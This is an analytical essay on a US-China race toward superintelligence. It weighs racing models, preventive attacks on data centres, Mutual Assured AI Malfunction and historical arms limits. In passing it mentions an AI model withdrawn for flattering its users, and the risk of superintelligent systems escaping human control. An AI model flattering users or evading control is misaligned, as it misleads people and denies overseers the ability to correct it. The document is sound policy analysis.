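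The historical evidence for the model is thin. Its authors match four cases to its predictions, including the missile gap, which they say led to an American build-up to more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. They contrast the space race, which the Soviet Union began in public, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which produced six weapons without prompting its rivals to build their own. The cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and they concede that the space race was less risky than many other technology races. South Africa's neighbours probably couldn't have joined a nuclear race even if the programme had been public.

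The atomic bomb shows how beliefs about decisiveness change behaviour. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and kept its work secret. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had shown that this was improbable, but some remained worried until the test was over.

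Nobody has measured m for AI, so governments have to act on their beliefs about it. The frontier bet implies that m is high, since its supporters expect a lead of months to settle the contest. The adoption bet implies that m is low. If both governments held the frontier bet, with the best Chinese AI systems close behind, they would be in the model's worst case, in which close rivals know they are close and think a small lead is decisive.

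Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the danger for this reason. They assume that both states know the same value of m, so their model does not cover a race between a state that believes m is high and one that believes it is low. I would be surprised if such a race were as safe as one between two states that believe m is low, since the state that believes it is high might cut corners whatever its rival thought.

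### Whether a faster race would be a calmer one

The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more optimistic about clarity. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states have to guess what their rivals can do and what they would tolerate. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

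A quick race would shorten that period. For it to be calm, governments would need to see published test results and the amount of computing power behind each model, though not the models themselves. Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists, because officials could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If both sides' simulations produced similar results, each would be less likely to misread the other.

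Kreps makes a good case that clarity about intentions is calming, but it doesn't follow that clarity about rank would be too. If A learned that B's new data centre was for hospital software, it could relax. But if both learned that they were level in a race they thought decisive, they would probably race harder. And if B learned that w was 0.8, it would know that it was 36 behind.

She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case a faster race might spare the world a decade or more of ambiguity. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within ten years and a few think it is already here. If the race is already short, speeding it up would avoid less ambiguity and take away time that governments need to prepare.

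Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects mainly to speed in his essay for the same collection. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release. By 2025 they reported outside testing lasting from a few days to a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing explains some of this change, but points out that companies were still releasing models with faults they could have caught. For instance, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

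He fears that governments will behave the same way as they adopt AI for national security, because they will come to see the disadvantage of being more careful than a rival as intolerable. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and channels that stabilized the Cold War, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

The collection's editors think the choice between these views will depend partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely, and there is some reason to think it does. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. When Anthropic and OpenAI issued their cryptography warning, they withheld the methods for good security reasons, but this left rivals with the ambiguity that Kreps wants to escape.

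Brundage has the better evidence, because he can cite what companies have done, while Kreps relies on a Cold War comparison and on uses of AGI that nobody has tried. But Brundage's evidence comes from commercial competition, and a defence ministry may be more patient than a company. He also doesn't answer Kreps's narrower argument that keeping progress secret has its own dangers. If rivals could agree to race slowly and openly, that would address both their concerns.

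### Eight possible worlds

Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which beliefs are right. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, proposed a method for doing this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). Their method uses three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a while at an uneven set of skills? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to the frontier? Each question has two possible answers, which combine into eight possible worlds.

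| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Likely contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | All-out race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States is alone at the top and can slow down for safety |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread, with defences as important as speed |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
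| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A long contest of innovation with lower stakes |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to spread products at home and abroad |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Something like the contest over 5G mobile networks |

A policy that suits one world can do harm in another. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as officials could enforce them. In World 7, China could quickly copy what it couldn't buy, so the controls would bring less benefit and might hurt American efforts to spread products abroad. They advise officials to decide which world is most likely, then check how each policy would work in the others, especially the most dangerous ones. They also want intelligence agencies to keep updating the odds. The even split in the two-bet example is a very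 simple way to hedge. Sullivan and Feldman's approach is more flexible, because a government can lean towards one bet and still prepare for the other.

World 2 is the two-bet example with w at 0.8. The frontier matters, and only the United States has bet on it. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could then develop AI at a more measured pace, but they expect that China would "likely flip into racing mode overnight" if its rival reached superintelligence. Since catching up is hard in this world, China might stay vulnerable for years and know it. World 2 would then change from one of the calmest of the eight worlds to one of the most tense.

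The three questions are less independent than they appear in the table. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be, and that American export controls affect how hard it is to catch up. A government's choices can therefore move it from one world to another.

Their framework doesn't allow for the two governments disagreeing about which world they are in. It places both in the same "world" and covers only what Washington should do there. But American officials might act as if they were in World 1 while Chinese officials acted as if they were in World 8. An American planner could allow for this by filling in a second copy of the table from Beijing's point of view, with a question about whether the United States is racing. The answers would still have to change over time,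 as American views of AGI have since Pecotic's 2019 comparison.

### How the case for racing counts against it

World 1 offers the strongest reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it also offers the strongest reason not to. For the sake of argument, they assume, as supporters of a race to superintelligence do, that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then examine what else those assumptions imply.

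If a state pursued a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. But a sudden leap would also give researchers the least time to learn how to control the system, and a race would draw people away from that work. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. Whoever ran the project would also have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

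Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they argue that anyone who believes in the prize must also take the dangers seriously, because both follow from the same assumption. This is convincing about control and domestic power. It is less convincing against officials who want a general technological lead over China and have no view about superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman say that seeking such a lead need not involve a race to build superintelligence.

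Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a state might race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. The state could keep its project secret, but the data centres and energy use would reveal it. Its rivals could hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Or its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, in which case, they argue, there would be no race to win and no reason to hurry.

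Their reply to this last possibility is the weakest step in the argument, because different bets create roughly that situation. In the example, State A spends 80 units on the frontier whether or not B is competing there. Aschenbrenner similarly argued for building a lead before China took AGI seriously. A better reply, made by Ó hÉigeartaigh and shared by Rendall and colleagues, is that American hurry could provoke China into racing. In the example, B may treat A's spending and speeches as evidence about w and start to doubt its own bet.

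A government's estimate of what its rival will do can by itself determine whether it races. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If inspections lowered the 20 percent to 5 and nothing else changed, it would hold back.

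For this reason they describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, making the contest a prisoner's dilemma.

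*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a more recent RAND study, starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In its single-round model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both states share, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. Katzke and Futerman start from a different game, but in both analyses fear of the technology gives rivals a reason to hold back, even if they do not trust each other.

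States with different bets may have different incentives to race. A state that doubts superintelligence will matter sees little to gain by racing alone, so it may stay out without any agreement. A rival betting on frontier AI would be only partly reassured, since one impressive model could change the doubter's mind.

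## How beliefs decide whether deterrence holds

A government that comes to believe in superintelligence late may be too far behind to catch up by spending more. It might then consider attacking its rival's AI programme. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines such preventive attacks in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He counts missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations among them. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who build them.

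Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, as part of its conflict with the United States. Jacob Stokes, an American specialist on China, has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI.

Writers on AI use "deterrence" for two opposite aims. Some want to deter states from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, while others want to deter such sabotage. Whether either works depends on what leaders think superintelligence would do.

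### When an attack seems worthwhile

In a simple example with made-up numbers, attacking a rival's AI programme pays only if

s × p × q × L > c

Here s is the chance that the attack works, and p is the chance that the rival's system will arrive if nobody attacks. q is the attacker's belief, from 0 to 1, that the system would be decisive. L is what the attacker would lose if the rival had a decisive system, and c is what it would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. All five numbers are the attacker's own estimates.

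If s is 0.4, p is 0.5, L is 100 and c is 10, an attack is worthwhile only when q is above 0.5. A government that puts q at 0.1 expects a benefit of 2 from attacking and leaves its rival alone. If a startling demonstration then raises q to 0.7, the expected benefit rises to 14 and an attack becomes worthwhile, even though neither the rival's programme nor the attacker's weapons have changed.

The numbers also change with time. A rival that fears an attack may spread its computers over many sites, which could cut s to 0.16. If its research also advances and p rises to 0.9, the threshold for q rises to about 0.69. A government with a q of 0.6 would have attacked earlier but no longer would, and one with a q of 0.7 would gain little by attacking. A government that becomes alarmed as late as Stalin did over the atomic bomb may have missed the best time to attack. This could keep the peace, but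 a government that expects its chances to worsen also has a reason to attack before it is sure.

A state needs much less conviction to attempt covert sabotage. With p and L at their original values, a cyberattack that has only a 0.1 chance of working but costs 1 is worth attempting at any q above 0.2. Mueller likewise argues that poor odds are little reason not to try a low-cost attack.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including the chance that an attack would make the rival work faster or only delay its success. If a successful open attack had only an even chance of permanently preventing the loss, its benefit would halve. The first threshold would then rise from 0.5 to 1, so even a government certain that the system would be decisive would expect no net gain from attacking.

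Deterrence also depends on where the computing power is located. Chinese companies rent about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Huawei has at Horinger, so an American strike on that site would miss most of what they use. Destroying the rest would mean attacking data centres in other countries. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively.

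Governments have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if there were clear evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. In the formula, such evidence would raise both p and q.

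*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a fuller framework for what pushes states towards such attacks. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang that the temptation to attack a rival's AI project could promote stability. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that sees its rival rushing to build superintelligence sabotages the project. If both sides expect to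 be sabotaged, neither should rush to build it.

For deterrence to work, each side must believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its own survival, either because the rival would control it or because nobody would. Each must also expect the other side to believe this.

Deterrence requires each side to detect a rival's race to build decisive AI capabilities in time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the activity to watch for is "intelligence recursion", which is AI research and development that runs without people, with a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation.

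Finally, each side must be able to disrupt a rival's project. States would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to destroying data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats this kind of standoff as a possible default, adds that states could improve their ability to monitor and sabotage a rival's work.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states can already do this. The data centres that train frontier models are too large and give off too much heat for companies to put them underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

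Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, a state attacks before it has been harmed. Whether the victim can identify the attacker matters little, because the expectation of sabotage is what discourages the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that states will attack a programme they fear than that they will attack a nuclear power's programme.

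### If only one side is afraid

Deterrence can fail when only one state expects superintelligence to be decisive. In the earlier example of two different bets, State A expects this and State B doubts it. If A rushes to build superintelligence, B sees no reason to interfere. A knows this, so nothing deters it.

If B builds a giant cluster of chips to serve its factories, A may threaten to destroy the cluster. To B, this looks like an attack on its economy. B never wanted superintelligence, so it could happily promise not to build it. But frontier models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a limit strict enough to satisfy A would probably also rule out models that B wants.

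Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They think a government will expect sabotage mostly if it believes its adversaries see AI beyond some point as either decisive or extremely dangerous. A government that doubts that AI would give a decisive advantage could therefore still take part in MAIM if it feared that a rival's system would escape human control. Xi Jinping has called for human control of AI, so Beijing may be open to that argument.

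The worst case is probably that B changes its mind while A's project is under way. While B's q is 0.1, it issues no warnings and sets no limits, and A gets most of the way to superintelligence. Then a demonstration raises B's q to 0.7, and B attacks a project that it never asked A to stop. A takes this for unprovoked aggression and retaliates. Deterrence could not have worked, because A learned of the threat only when B carried it out.

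The United States and China may be in a similar position now, since China's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chips suggest it doubts that a short lead would be decisive. Mueller adds that China might not attack even if it took AGI seriously. It could instead let the Americans reach AGI first, then quickly steal the results and put them to better use. An attack would damage the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

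If this is China's plan, better security at American laboratories could give China less reason to leave the research alone, because it could no longer steal the results.

Some critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states have the foresight to act as MAIM expects. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare attacks on it. They add that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones.

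That assumption comes close to mirror-imaging. Analysts can also recognise a threat without convincing their leader, as when Stalin dismissed his spies' warnings of a German invasion. The point about preparation is stronger, because if a cyber command already has access to a rival's data centres, a leader who becomes alarmed late can still use it.

### Whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone

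In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The unwanted action must require a state to cross a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain, and the state must respond to costs and benefits.

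Abecassis thinks the red lines are MAIM's biggest weakness. Fully automated research is a late warning sign, and some people think superintelligence could follow too quickly for anyone to respond. AI also takes over research a little at a time, so no single step seems worth a war. Foreign governments have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance, when even its developers often can't predict them and can improve them after training.

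Supporters of MAIM hope that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

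The power grid is an easier case because everyone would notice a national blackout, and no company would cause one in the normal course of business. AI companies already use AI to help train new models because it makes them more productive, so if crossing the line is a matter of degree, the leading companies may be partly across it.

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis accepts that the exercises are a small sample.

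Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, object that a state would lose about as much by stopping as by being attacked, since it loses its project either way. Suppose a project is worth 100 to the state building it, and sabotage has a 40 percent chance of destroying it. Going ahead is worth 60 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat of losing the project can't persuade the state to stop.

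To deter it, the rival would have to threaten other harm greater than 60, such as attacks on targets outside the AI sector. Abecassis similarly concludes that if sabotage only delays the project, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which makes escalation much more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state expecting sabotage must spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows its research. In the example, if the project and its protection together cost 50, going ahead would be worth only 10, and a much smaller extra threat would be enough to deter the state. They also say MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't stop superintelligence. It might steer a state away from the riskiest methods, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. These points are reasonable, but they defend a weaker version of MAIM, in which threats slow and steer the race but don't stop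 it.

The RAND paper also calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. A government will find this argument convincing only if it already thinks superintelligence brings dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument may be that the race itself creates the danger of a mistaken or premature attack, which would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Still, announcing the policy could increase that danger, because a threat to bomb data centres would show a sceptical government that its rival thinks superintelligence is worth a war.

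Even if MAIM works at first, it might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to make huge data centres less necessary, leaving fewer obvious targets. Improved security could also prevent sabotage by spies and hackers, leaving missiles as the only option. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

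### Mueller's three strategies

Mueller asks how the United States or China could discourage attacks on its own AI. He sorts the options into three strategies, each of which changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

| Strategy | Effect in the formula | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Lowers s | Harden, hide and duplicate sites, or strike the attacker's weapons first | Defences cost money up front, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
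| Threaten and respond | Raises c | Promise retaliation that goes beyond the attacker's AI sector | Threats are less believable against small or deniable attacks |
| Reassure and reward | Lowers L | Share technology, or allow rivals to see more of the work | Suspicion fades slowly, and governments can break promises |

With the first set of numbers, halving s, doubling c or halving L would each raise the threshold for q from 0.5 to 1. But these strategies can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may ease a rival's fears but also improve that rival's ability to attack. Mueller sees fewer conflicts with spare capacity and better methods of identifying attackers, since neither gives a state much power to harm others.

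Protection also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening a project in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation, while Mueller wants states to reduce weaknesses that invite attack. Which advice is better depends on what the rival believes. A rival that doubts superintelligence will probably ignore a programme to disperse data centres, but one that already fears it may see the programme as a sign that its last chance to attack is coming.

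Reassurance matters because leaders compare an attack with the future they expect without one. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, when leaders who thought their position was desperate started a disastrous war. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

Some of the RAND authors have since proposed alternatives to threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however the race goes, partly by making its AI sector more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

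### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AGI

In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a state without AGI would lose as much as people fear. He argues that invading a country remains dangerous as long as that country can hit back at a few of the invader's cities, however many AGI-run drones the invader has.

To escape this danger, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to block almost every one that the rival launched. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make the strike harder by using decoys or by moving its weapons according to private coin tosses, which no machine could predict.

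Fearon thinks defence would be no easier. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably. A frightened state might also smuggle in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders. It could also isolate its nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks. Fearon accepts that an AGI capable of controlling people's minds could defeat all these measures, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be anyone's main worry.

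This contradicts Aschenbrenner's prediction that better sensors would find submarines and tiny drones would disable missiles. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

Fearon thinks nuclear weapons can protect a weak state, as in the case of North Korea. Its population is 7 percent of the American total and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one.

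Leaders who accepted this would estimate q or L to be much lower. If L fell from 100 to 40 in the first example, the expected benefit of an attack would be at most 8, less than the attack's cost of 10. Even a government certain that its rival would get a great advantage from AGI would then not attack the programme.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives further reasons to expect a smaller advantage. Both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and simple nets, and he expects armies to find similar ways to counter AGI. Winning battles also may not achieve a country's political goals, since the United States, despite its military power, could not establish the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq.

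Rendall and colleagues object that people can't judge what a superintelligence could do, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a serious objection to confident claims about the distant future, but it gives less support to the frontier bet, which depends on what a country could do with a lead of months. In that time, the country would still have to build the sensors and interceptors and get them to work together.

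### What happens if leaders disbelieve Fearon

Leaders act on their own estimates of q and L, so a war could start even if Fearon is right. A government with a q of 0.7 that put L at 100 would attack, even if the true L were 40. It would also help little if only one side accepted his argument, because that side would still have to guard against an attack by the other.

Nobody can test a first strike in advance, which helps Fearon's case but also makes frightened leaders hard to reassure. A cautious attacker wants to be nearly certain that the strike would work, while a cautious defender wants to be nearly certain that it would fail, and neither can get that certainty. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike calmly. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears could make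 states quick to attack.

States may also take dangerous precautions. Fearon notes that concern about American missile defences appears to have contributed to Russia's development of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a more extreme possibility, in which a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea to disable data centres without directly killing anyone. It would be gambling that its victim would not respond by attacking cities.

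For these reasons, Mueller advises the country leading the race not to oversell what AGI could do in war or coercion, especially when its rival feels insecure. His advice is mainly for Washington, but he concedes that the government has little influence compared with companies that use such claims to attract investment. American officials have since done roughly the opposite, as in Bessent's "game over" remark and Trump's order to call the technology "super intelligence". If Chinese leaders take this language literally, it could raise their q without any change in what American models can do.

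Mueller's advice is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because he wants leaders to fear superintelligence less, while MAIM works only if they fear it enough to threaten a rival over it. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI might become and perhaps make an attack more likely, or they can say little and hope that the technology turns out to be stabilising. If superintelligence would be decisive, saying little is also dangerous, because leaders would find out late and suddenly.

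Washington could follow Mueller's advice without hiding anything. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts what a model did in tests without claiming that whoever owns its successor will win every future war.

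## Past arms limits between states that valued a weapon differently

Such talks could lead to mutual restraint, but Washington and Beijing would be negotiating over capabilities they value differently. Rivals have agreed to limit arms before, with mixed results. In 1922 five naval powers limited battleships, which nearly all their admirals thought would decide a war at sea. In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and another limiting missile defences, though they had disagreed about the value of both. The Soviet Union mostly kept to the limits on missile defences, but when it signed the ban on biological weapons it had already approved a huge secret programme to make them.

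### The battleship limits of 1922

In 1921, most admirals considered capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) the most important warships. Some airmen disagreed. That July, American bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test, though it was at anchor with no crew to defend it. The admirals' shared belief made a bargain easier to write because every navy wanted to count the same ships. The Washington Naval Treaty required the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships between them, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*. Its limits on other ships were looser.

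| Type of ship | Limit on each ship | Limit on each navy's total |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan; 175,000 tons each for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for two converted ships | 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, 60,000 each for France and Italy |
| Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None |

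The negotiators left the number of smaller ships unlimited partly in exchange for the limit on battleships. France at first demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, and concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that, according to the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The dispute over smaller ships grew so heated that the negotiators gave up on capping the number of these ships, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

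Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals' because it expected to do worse without a treaty. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw an advantage in mutual cuts because they would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan in the Pacific. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen American factories and thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race. He called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

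Navies then put more effort into the ships they could still build. The limit of 10,000 tons for a single cruiser became the standard size for new ones, which hurt Britain. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Royal Navy wanted 70 cruisers to police the empire and could not afford that many at that size, so Britain sought lower limits at conferences in 1927 and 1930. Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* says the treaty also influenced the design of very large destroyers and submarines.

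The treaty also made large aircraft carriers easier to build. According to a U.S. Navy history, the powers had already used most of their battleship allowance but hardly any of their carrier allowance. A navy with half-built battlecruisers could scrap them or turn two into carriers. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, which at 33,000 tons each took up almost half of its carrier allowance. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The two countries would probably have built carriers without the treaty, but perhaps smaller ones and later.

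In London in 1930, negotiators tried to close some of the gaps by capping the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, also limited most submarines to 2,000 tons each. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later.

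Japan still believed in battleships, since it went on to build the two largest in history. Its naval officers increasingly resented being limited to 60 percent of the American total in the ship they thought decisive. The shared belief that battleships were decisive had given the negotiators something to count, but it also made a lower limit hard to accept.

### Missile defence, 1967 to 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) intercepts incoming nuclear missiles. By the mid-1960s many American scientists thought that such defences would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200, and that a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's missiles. The victim could fire back only 200, and the attacker's defence would stop them all. If the victim had fired first, 800 of its missiles would have got through. Each side would therefore have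 a strong reason to attack first in a crisis. A worried rival could also build 200 more missiles, so that 400 would survive a surprise attack and 200 would get through. The defence would then have led to an arms race and provided little safety.

American leaders first made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defence at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained the argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin over lunch. *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

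The State Department's summary of the talks, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, shows that Kosygin objected to limiting defences alone. He said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension and saw no point in banning defences while the missiles multiplied. He was shocked that McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, which he took for a commercial approach to the problem. But he was willing to consider offence and defence together, and McNamara replied that he had meant both all along. Kosygin still would not set a date for talks, and said the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

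The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler offers one explanation for the change in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992). He credits an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a theory of how something works. Nobody had experienced a war between nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. In his account, the American experts helped create an international understanding of arms control.

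The idea could have reached Moscow through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had met unofficially since 1957. Rani assesses the evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, drawing much of it from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but by the end of the year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* says that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

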